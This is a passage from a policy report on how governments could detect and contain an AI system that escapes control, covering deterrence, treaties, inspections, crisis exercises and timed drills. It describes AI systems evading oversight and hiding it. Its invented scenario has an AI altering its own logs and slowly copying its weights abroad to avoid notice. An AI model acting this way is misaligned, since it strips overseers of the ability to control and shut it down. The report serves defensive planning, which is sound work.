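MAIM could also slow the response because a government that admitted one of its companies had lost control of an AI would be giving its rival a reason to attack. It might therefore stay silent when Washington and Beijing most needed to communicate. The rival could reduce this problem by promising not to attack a project whose host had reported a failure and was shutting it down. Routine covert sabotage would also make a loss of control harder to confirm, because engineers who found altered logs or a corrupted training run would have to work out whether a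 foreign agency or their own AI was responsible.

Delaney observes that anyone who favours MAIM should not want developers to adopt the strictest cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to monitor and disrupt their projects. The same weaknesses would also make it easier for thieves to steal a model's weights or for an AI system to escape.

### The best case for MAIM

MAIM is most convincing as a way of influencing a government months before a takeoff. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that people are most likely to lose control during a recursion, when AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. If fear of sabotage persuaded governments to keep people involved in the research, it would reduce that danger directly. Even a government that went ahead with a recursion might choose less risky methods, or divert money and time from research to protecting its data centres.

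The threat of sabotage might also lead to inspections, which would help in any emergency. Governments seldom let rivals into their most valuable facilities out of goodwill, but they might to avoid an attack. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threats are justified and needs justified threats to obtain inspections. This is a serious problem for the first inspection but a smaller one afterwards, because the state could use what it learned from each inspection to judge whether its next threat was justified.

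Even this version assumes that a government chooses whether to start a recursion. In 2026 private companies were automating their research gradually, with no single decisive step that a president had to approve. For deterrence to work, the threatened government would have to be able to monitor its own companies and stop them.

MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments can observe both more easily than they can observe research, and they would have more time to respond to a breach. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would also have worked better before companies had built the data centres, because governments would now have to dismantle facilities that already cross the line instead of just not building them.

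### The turn towards resilience in 2026

Several proposals in 2026 moved away from mutual vulnerability. Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would protect and disperse its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly through many small advances, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, along with defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and does not try to restrict the pace of progress. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if anyone steals model weights or attacks its AI infrastructure. Under MAIM, a rival could interpret efforts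 to protect AI projects as preparation for a bid for dominance.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) instead looks for ways to reassure countries that might be tempted to attack. One is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how American AI models behave. Delaney thinks an ordinary promise would hardly bind a country that had since become unstoppable. He suggests that a specification might, if it also required the AI to block any successor built without the same safeguard. The United States may be reluctant to constrain itself that much. Reassurance may still be worth attempting, because even mistaken fear can cause a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that worries about a disabling first strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis, whether or not AI made such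 a strike possible. They urge the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China into a race it does not yet seem intent on running.

The weak point of Mazarr's alternative is his forecast of gradual progress, just as the weak point of MAIM is the reply about months and years. In a fast takeoff, an industry that had dispersed its computers, hidden some of them and added backups to survive a foreign attack would also be harder for its own government to shut down. A runaway system could use the same backups. Planners who choose resilience would therefore need to give the host government a tested way to switch off every protected site, and keep both foreign saboteurs and the AI from gaining control of it.

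## What slow institutions can contribute before a takeoff

Much of what governments would need in an emergency, such as a tested off-switch at every large data centre, would take years to put in place. Treaty conferences, scientific panels and standards committees are too slow to respond to a fast takeoff, but they can do some of this work beforehand. Their contributions help only if they shorten a step of the response or allow more time for it.

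In the first section's example, the response took 90 hours and the window was 72. Suppose agreed definitions and record formats cut confirmation from 24 hours to 12, a contact list cuts notification from 4 hours to 1, and orders drafted in advance cut the decision from 10 hours to 4. The response would then take 69 hours, which is 3 hours less than the window. No single one of these savings would be enough, and detection would still take 40 hours.

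### Agreed terms and people to call

Officials who disagree about what loss of control means will lose time arguing about it while they try to confirm an incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, offers a definition that would suit an emergency in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Under this definition, people have lost control of an AI system that acts by itself once they can no longer count on being able to steer it, limit it or shut it down. The definition in the International AI Safety Report 2026 also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, which officials might not know until too late. The definitions differ even though Yoshua Bengio helps lead both groups.

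Duty officers need a threshold as well as a definition to know when to call another country. The US–China channel's published terms also lack a threshold. Banking regulators use thresholds to impose duties in advance. According to Chatham House, they score the world's most important banks and automatically apply closer supervision and higher capital charges above certain scores. A similar rule could require an AI developer to staff an emergency line and admit inspectors once its research speed passed a set level. Because these duties would begin long before a crisis, the eleven weeks METR needed to measure research speed at Anthropic would matter less.

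Naming contacts in advance is the easiest contribution. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat unread for about 36 hours because the company sent it to an address for tips from the public. The 1986 nuclear early-notification convention requires each government to name a contact point that others can reach at any hour. The International Health Regulations have required something similar for disease outbreaks since 2007.

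A government that has someone to call may still call late. Under the health rules, a country should assess an urgent event within 48 hours and notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of the assessment. A government that used all of this time would send its notice after 72 hours, just as the window in the example closed.

### Tests and records that a rival would accept

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails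 for AI* (2026) reports. If governments used the same tests, they could repeat each other's results instead of taking them on trust, and so confirm them faster.

Shared tests would still have the weaknesses of today's tests. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

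In an emergency, a standard for keeping records would probably save more time than a standard for measuring capabilities. OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the break-in by comparing records. A record-keeping standard could specify how long companies must keep their agents' logs, where they must store copies that the agents cannot edit, and which details identify a model. Governments could adopt it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

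Scientific assessments take too long to confirm an incident in progress. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in 72 days after the break-in began, and the International AI Safety Report is annual. But these bodies can settle general questions beforehand. The panel found that current training methods can leave agents with goals of their own, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. A delegate who dismissed a runaway system as science fiction would now contradict the UN's own scientists. The Security Council avoided a similar argument in 1950 because the General Assembly had already made a finding about South Korea's government.

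### Inspectors who have already arrived

Inspections could also speed up confirmation, but only if the inspectors are nearby. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another country. The inspected government gets at least 12 hours' notice and can keep the inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, so even with the minimum notice, access can take five days. No government demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

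Nuclear inspectors can be faster. Under an agreement that many countries have accepted, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) normally gives 24 hours' notice before visiting an additional location, but as little as two hours if its inspectors are already at the site. This is a reason to station inspectors permanently at the largest AI data centres, as MIRI's draft treaty would do for monitored training runs.

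Such an arrangement would take years to negotiate, and China might still refuse to give outsiders access to model weights. A more limited agreement that let inspectors see a site's power use and network connections, but not its models, might be possible. Inspectors could not tell from this whether a system had escaped control, but they could confirm that a data centre had stopped, which is the proof each government would want during a joint pause.

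### Agreements drafted in advance

No group of governments could negotiate a treaty in 72 hours, but they might be able to activate one. Wilkinson and colleagues make this case in their study for Chatham House, which recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments draft in calm conditions and keep ready for a crisis. Chatham House sets three requirements for them:

1. **A settled core.** Governments agree on the scope, main obligations and wording, and in general terms on how to manage compliance.
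2. **Separate modules.** Officials can choose the parts that fit the crisis and amend them later.
3. **Existing enforcement.** Governments are ready to use bodies and powers they already have.

The study suggests that governments could draft such a text first and settle enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty later, when they approve it and bring it into force. This makes drafting easier, but those questions need to be settled before a crisis that lasts only hours. The sovereignty question of whether a foreign official may halt a Chinese data centre would probably take longer to settle than everything else in the text.

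An agreement already in force but dormant until a stated event would work better than an unsigned draft, which would still need signatures and, in many countries, the legislature's approval. Under the dormant agreement, governments would only have to decide whether the event had occurred. That could be enough in a takeoff lasting many months if the warning came early.

### How strong the historical evidence is

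Chatham House bases much of its case on three crises in other fields. It credits four conditions for the effective response to the 2007–08 financial crisis: all the major economies were suffering, experts understood how the trouble spread, capable institutions already existed, and a few had enough authority to bypass the usual vetoes. Covid-19 was at least as urgent, but governments disputed its origins and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

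The third case, the WannaCry ransomware of May 2017, is the only one that moved at anything like the speed of a fast takeoff. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. An independent researcher stopped the spread the same evening by buying a domain name, and some British health trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. Britain later reformed its handling of cyber crises, which the study counts as a domestic success, though it finds that WannaCry produced minimal international governance. Microsoft had released a patch for the vulnerability two months before the attack, so prevention would have helped far more than a faster meeting.

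The other two cases also give weaker support than they seem to. Central banks took days or weeks to act in 2008, rather than hours, and the reforms that the study praises took years. Covid-19 is evidence against any simple claim that having institutions in place makes the difference. In 2020 governments already had a permanent health organisation, binding reporting rules and contact points, which is more than they have for AI, but their responses still fragmented. Chatham House reasonably blames the organisation's weakness, but this implies that an institution's authority matters more than its existence.

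The study covers three cases chosen for their variety and explains their outcomes in hindsight. It describes itself as a source of insights, not a comprehensive audit, and its method cannot show how often governments prepare an agreement and then ignore it in a crisis. The cases support the more modest conclusion that preparation helps governments that already want to cooperate. If China believed that an American AI accident was an attack, the crisis would resemble Covid-19 much more than the 2008 financial crisis.

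### How long agreements take

| Agreement | Starting point | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear early-notification convention | Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | September 1986, after 5 months | October 1986 |
| Revised International Health Regulations | First SARS cases, November 2002 | May 2005, after 2½ years | June 2007 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Covid-19 emergency declared, January 2020 | May 2025, after more than 5 years | Requires an agreed annex, then 60 ratifications |

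Chernobyl is a better argument for drafting in advance than the example Chatham House uses. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. A Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow announced the accident that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion. That would leave about four hours of a 72-hour window. Experts then wrote the convention in about four weeks that summer, partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985 and the Soviet Union wanted an agreement.

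Chatham House's own example is the Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. Countries first proposed such an amendment in 2009, and the United States and others had a full draft ready years before governments agreed to it in 2016. It did not take effect until 2019. The draft did little to bring governments to agreement, though it saved time once the politics had changed.

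The Pandemic Agreement shows how much can remain unsettled even after a disaster like Covid-19, which had killed more than 7 million people by the official count. According to Chatham House, the agreement's guidance on critical matters such as fair access to vaccines and long-term funding is either missing or non-binding.

### Why people would obey an order

Broad membership slows negotiations but can speed up the last step of a response. Chatham House finds that leaders can decide quickly in a crisis if others accept their authority as legitimate, but responses fragment or stall if others contest it.

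This would matter most if copies of a system had spread to many countries. A hosting company would probably disconnect a copy sooner if its government had already agreed to a procedure for requests to disconnect one than if a ministry first had to work out what the caller wanted and whether to trust them.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every country, in July 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The Dialogue could help officials from these countries understand an emergency request, though it has no emergency role itself. Poorer countries had little influence over the rules that followed the financial crisis. A government with as little influence over AI rules would have less reason to comply with a request that arrives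 at night and without proof.

Some governments also want powers of their own. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that any contract selling a country access to an AI model should let that country cut the model off in an emergency. Barbados could then protect its own networks without asking Washington, although the model would keep running elsewhere.

### What existed for AI in December 2026

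| Initiative | Status | Use in a crisis of hours |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Published annually | Background knowledge |
| UN scientific panel | First brief in September 2026 | A definition of loss of control |
| UN Global Dialogue | First held in July 2026 | None |
| Paris Call | Signed in November 2026 | Shutdown mechanisms, once companies have them; alerts, once someone builds a system |
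| Guterres's framework | Proposed in November 2026, due within a year | None yet |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed in November 2026, for agreement in 2027 | None yet |

The Paris Call comes closest to something usable. Developers that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. That goes further than the American order of June 2026, which did not stop Anthropic's internal use. But the commitment is voluntary, has no deadline, and would not cover a copy that had escaped the developer's control.

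Its section on alerts is weaker. The signatories called rapid alert systems essential and recognised the value of sharing timely information about "AI control incidents". But they did not set a time limit or name anyone to receive an alert, and they promised only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments did commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could speed up detection if a developer's staff saw a problem that its managers were ignoring.

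Neither the United States nor China was among the nine governments that first signed the Paris Call, and Google was not among the companies. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight. He wants governments to develop it within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Better reporting of near misses would help governments recognise early signs, but the proposal doesn't cover who would decide in an emergency. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone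 else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage risks, and AI serves the public good. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If those standards set a reporting deadline in hours and specify who receives the reports, they could be useful before anyone signs the compact.

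A British cybersecurity bill is more specific than any of these international texts. It would give essential services, data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computer systems 24 hours to report serious attacks. That would cover some AI break-ins, but a developer that noticed its own model evading oversight might not have to report it as an attack.

### Limits that lengthen the window

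Governments could also agree to slow AI development, which would give every step of the response more time. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, went further and called for a halt to recursive self-improvement. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence.

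A limit's design determines when in the takeoff it adds time. In the 307-day example, the first doubling of software quality took 90 days and the tenth took 4. The table compares two possible rules. One halves the chips available for AI research, which makes every doubling take twice as long in that model. The other requires a 30-day outside review before each doubling and stops research during the review.

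| Rule | Ten doublings | Last four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 298 days | 29 days |
| Half the chips | 595 days | 58 days |
| 30-day review before each doubling | 598 days | 149 days |

Both rules delay the tenth doubling by about ten months. But the reviews add as much time to a four-day doubling as to a 90-day one, so they give governments far more time near the end, when they would need it most, than the other rule does. The reviews would be harder to enforce, because reviewers would have to recognise when a doubling was complete, and a developer could gain months by secretly continuing its research. In practice, governments might require a review before a developer used each new model for AI research.

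Neither rule would slow a system that had already escaped. Limits on further research would not have slowed OpenAI's agents once they were inside Hugging Face's servers. The limits would give people more weeks before an escape to notice signs of evasion and improve their defences, but they could still have only hours to respond after one.

The limits would also have to be in force before the takeoff. Formal talks on the Pandemic Agreement took about three and a half years. At that pace, AI talks starting in December 2026 would finish in mid-2030, but the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Talks as fast as those that followed Chernobyl would finish in time, but the countries that host most of the compute would have to want an agreement, and the United States has so far opposed one.

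### False comfort and lost time

This diplomacy may do harm if leaders mistake it for protection. A minister who has signed a declaration on human control may feel less pressure to pass a law or pay for a night shift. The same few specialists also tend to write the communiqués, advise on legislation and prepare for emergencies, so working on a summit text leaves them less time for the other two. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked teeth. Aguirre welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination but said the situation required practical solutions, such as licensing and liability. Even Chatham House concedes that open multilateral dialogues will probably be too slow for an emergency response.

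Britain's government, for example, will put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If talks on the compact stall, Britain could have neither an agreement nor a law.

Supporters can answer that voluntary work often looks useless until a crisis. The IAEA's 1985 guidelines helped governments write a binding convention within months of Chernobyl, even though they had not made Moscow report the accident promptly. The Paris Call came 111 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, less time than passed between Chernobyl and the nuclear convention. Contact lists and record formats also need far less attention from leaders than a treaty does, and abandoning the talks would not by itself create a faster mechanism.

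This reply is convincing for work that changes what someone can do in an emergency, but not for another statement of principles. The critics are right to object to the order in which Britain is proceeding. A domestic law that let an official stop a model would still work if the compact failed, and if the compact succeeded, Britain would have a power it could use in coordination with other countries.

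## Rehearsing a response and timing it

A government can find out before a crisis whether a response would be fast enough by having the people involved rehearse it and timing them, which a written plan cannot replace. West and Gologorsky (2026), in *Train as you fight*, make this case for cyber defence, where realistic exercises expose blind spots that checklists miss. Most AI exercises so far have been tabletop games, in which players talk through an invented emergency. These games are good for finding gaps in a plan, but they give little idea of how many hours each step would take.

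### What players did in AI exercises

RAND has run the largest known series of these exercises. Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes one of the scenarios, a pandemic, which RAND ran ten times with 119 participants.

The scenario closest to a loss of control is "Robot Insurgency", which *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) ran four times. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread around the world.

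The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to ready forces around Taiwan when they blamed China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks when they blamed a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. A few measures made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres. In every run, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it, and they did not know what to unplug first. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to coordinate a response. All four groups wanted a back channel to China.

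These findings come from a small, mixed group. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and in one run 11 of the 12 players were analysts. The players also didn't have to work out who was responsible, which is the hardest step. An expert told them after a week of game time, more than twice the 72-hour window. The exercise therefore shows that attribution matters, but not how long it would take.

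European officials had similar trouble in three exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed the exercises for Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to cyberattacks by criminals who used a fictional AI model. In the scenario, the state had publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing. They depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations were too slow to help.

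Luo and Miailhe (2026) report on an exercise in Dalian, China, in August 2026, in which about forty people from a dozen economies managed a disruption to shipping and trade over three rounds. In each round, every participant recorded how worried they were, how much economic damage they expected and how well they understood the cause. Worry and expected damage rose sharply from the second round, but understanding stayed low until late in the exercise. This supports letting a duty officer act on an unconfirmed report, since a response that began only after the cause was confirmed would probably come too late.

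The Dalian participants also had no agreed channel for communication between countries, so they improvised one, and cooperation came late. In February, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, had proposed filling this gap with a regional network of AI crisis contacts built on existing networks of cyber-response teams.

Few exercises have tested a plan. At an April 2025 simulation of a possible loss of control, one attendee remarked that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA is an exception. In June 2024 it brought together more than 50 AI experts to practise sharing information about an incident, according to Akin's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. A second exercise tried out a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure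 operators, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Both CISA exercises concerned security incidents rather than an AI system acting on its own.

The G7 group of large economies plans tabletop drills on AI risks in finance, but officials had set no date by mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Meanwhile, Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI company executives are preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophe, mainly by trying to educate members of Congress. This might improve the laws passed after a disaster, but it would not help anyone stop one.

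### What a game cannot show

The AI Futures Project's game, based on *AI 2027*, covers a whole takeoff. Participants play the US government, China, an AI company, the public and the AI systems themselves, and a facilitator rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and represents one to three months, according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. At that rate, a 72-hour window would pass in one to three minutes, which is far too short to test an emergency response, though the game may teach players about strategy.

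A person also has to play the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes taking that role and admits that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be. A response that beats a human player might therefore still fail against a real system.

The designers' assumptions can also decide the result. One participant played two versions of the game. In the first, a cautious and competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the cautious and competent one, but it had less leverage and the AI systems won easily. Neither result is evidence of how likely such a government is.

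Players also don't face the stakes a president would. In Intelligence Rising, a game academics have run since 2019, four teams spend four or five hours competing to develop AI, and those that fall behind sometimes turn to military action, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Players may attack more readily than a real leader would because nobody can die, or a frightened leader might be more reckless than any player.

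Failures in a crisis game are more reliable evidence than successes. If officials cannot name the person who can disconnect a data centre when they are under no real pressure, they are unlikely to do better in an emergency. But if they agree on a joint pause within a few hours, that may only be because the agreement has no real consequences.

### Drills that run in real time

The International Atomic Energy Agency's largest nuclear emergency exercise, ConvEx-3, takes place every three to five years. Romania hosted the June 2025 exercise, which simulated an accident at its Cernavodă power plant. Over 36 hours, more than 70 countries exchanged notices and coordinated their advice to the public as they would after a real accident. The agency also runs much smaller drills that check little more than whether national contact points answer.

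Tsunami agencies have even less time. Warning centres around the Indian Ocean regularly send test messages, and national offices record when they arrive. This practice lets agencies warn people before the facts are complete. In March 2011 Japan's meteorological agency issued its first tsunami warning three minutes after the earthquake. The warning badly underestimated the waves, and the agency later raised its forecast. An AI alert could work the same way, with a first notice in minutes and corrections afterwards, though the 2011 case shows that people may act on the first figure and miss the correction.

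Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, adds an opponent. Teams defend simulated national networks against live attacks while they answer legal questions, brief leaders and deal with the press, so the lawyers face those questions before a real crisis. In November 2026 the same centre held Crossed Swords, an exercise in offensive operations with more than 250 participants (Teige, 2026, *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*). Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, reports that AI agents took part. Using agents as the opponent in a containment drill would partly solve Adler's problem, because they work at machine speed. They would still be weaker than the system that planners fear.

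### What to time

An AI drill could begin with a harmless fake sign of trouble in a developer's logs. Observers would time each step of the response separately, because a single total would not show which steps were slow.

| Step | When the clock stops | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone reports the planted sign | Nobody reads the log until Monday |
| Confirm | A second source with its own records agrees | The two sides dispute the facts, or the developer is the only source |
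| Notify | A person with power to act acknowledges the alert | Calls go unanswered, or the message lands in a general inbox |
| Decide | That person issues a valid order | Lawyers see the legal power for the first time, or two offices each think the other is in charge |
| Carry out | An independent meter shows that the site has stopped | Engineers cannot find the switch, or a hospital system fails along with the model |

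The drill should start at night or on a holiday, with no warning to staff and one important person unavailable. In some runs, the organisers should cut off ordinary email and telephones or send the duty officer a forged message that all is well. They should also tell rival governments about the drill beforehand, because a sudden shutdown of American data centres could look like preparation for an attack.

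Passing a few drills is weak evidence that a mechanism is reliable. One that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten independent drills in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with about 95% confidence, a mechanism would have to pass 59 in a row. Shutting down a large data centre 59 times for practice is unrealistic, but weekly calls to each duty officer would reach that number in just over a year. Washington and Beijing could test their new channel this way without agreeing on anything else about AI.

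### One incident under five arrangements

In this invented scenario, an AI system at an American developer alters its own activity log at 6 p.m. on a Friday, which is the first usable sign of trouble. The system has begun copying its weights to rented computers abroad, slowly to avoid notice. The weights total just over 2 terabytes and it sends them at 8 megabytes a second, so the copy will be complete after 72 hours, at 6 p.m. on Monday. Switching off the data centre before then would contain the system.

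The table combines assumed times with times from real events. The 40 hours for detection, 24 for confirmation and 12 for the shutdown are the assumptions from the first section. The standing body takes an assumed 4 hours to receive the alert and then 15 to vote, as the Security Council did in 1950. The two governments in the small-group channel halve the confirmation time by comparing records, and take 9 hours to agree, the average in the earlier model. The government acting alone takes 23 hours from warning to order, as Washington did in June 2026, and confirms very little. The duty officer's two hours are also assumed.

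| Arrangement | Detect | Confirm | Notify and decide | Carry out | Total hours | Site stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing body | 40 | 24 | 19 | 12 | 95 | Tuesday, 5 p.m. |
| One government alone | 40 | 0 | 23 | 12 | 75 | Monday, 9 p.m. |
| Small-group channel | 40 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 73 | Monday, 7 p.m. |
| Pre-delegated office | 40 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 54 | Sunday, midnight |
| Automatic trigger | 40 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 52 | Sunday, 10 p.m. |

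An engineer notices the altered log at 10 a.m. on Sunday, when more than half the weights have been copied. Either the automatic trigger or the duty officer would stop the transfer with about a quarter left to send. The standing body would not receive the alert until 2 p.m. on Monday, four hours before the copy is complete, and would vote at 5 a.m. on Tuesday, 11 hours too late. This timeline assumes that nobody vetoes the decision and that the developer obeys it.

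The two middle results are too close to the limit to show whether the response would arrive in time. A government acting alone misses the window by three hours here, but adding June's 28 hours to the detection time gave 68 hours, which is inside it. The totals differ because Anthropic needed only about five hours to withdraw its models from customers, while a full shutdown is assumed to take 12. If officials had sent their letter four hours earlier, when they first gave Anthropic a deadline, the total would be 71 hours and the response would succeed.

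The two governments have 8 hours to agree, and the small-group channel misses that deadline by one hour on average. Still, in the earlier model, where each government takes six hours on average, both answer in time in about 54% of cases. A drill should therefore record the whole range of times, because an arrangement might work more often than not even if its average falls just after the deadline, or fail often even if its average falls just before it.

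This case assumes that the developer has installed a monitor that raises the alarm immediately and has practised cutting the site off from outside networks within 15 minutes. Cutting the connection stops the copying, and engineers can then spend 12 hours shutting the system down. The totals fall to about 43 hours for the standing body, 23 for one government alone, 21 for the small group, just over 2 for the duty officer and 15 minutes for the automatic trigger, all within the 72-hour window. In this incident, the faster alarm and practised disconnection save 52 hours under every arrangement, more than any change in who decides.

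### Windows of six hours and six months

The system would take six hours to send a full copy of its weights at 96 megabytes a second, or six months at about 0.13 megabytes a second. The next table applies the same response times to all three windows. "With upgrades" means the developer has the instant alarm and the practised disconnection.

| Arrangement | Six hours | 72 hours | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
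| Standing body | Fails | Passes with upgrades | Passes |
| One government alone | Fails | Passes with upgrades | Passes |
| Small-group channel | Fails | Passes with upgrades | Passes |
| Pre-delegated office | Passes with upgrades | Passes | Passes |
| Automatic trigger | Passes with upgrades | Passes | Passes |

Nobody can finish confirming the alarm within six hours. Even if Washington and Beijing skipped confirmation, they would agree in time in only about 38% of cases. A government acting alone could meet the deadline if it had already given one official the power to disconnect the site, but that would be a domestic arrangement, not an international one. The duty officer would have nearly four hours to spare, enough for a deputy to step in if the officer missed the call. Most alarms at this speed would be false, so the disconnection has to be brief and easy to reverse.

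On paper, every arrangement easily passes if it has six months, but people who think they have months do not work at emergency speed. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest break-in of 2026, and the Security Council met on AI 64 days after OpenAI disclosed its own break-in. At that pace, the Council would first meet with about 26 days of the six months left. In the 307-day takeoff, if the window closed as the takeoff ended, the software would by then be about 48 times better than when the first sign appeared.

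In the six-month case, politics would be a bigger obstacle than lack of time, since more time would not remove a veto. But six months would let governments do things that are impossible in 72 hours, such as repeating each other's tests, sending inspectors and perhaps even adopting a new agreement, as they did within five months of Chernobyl.
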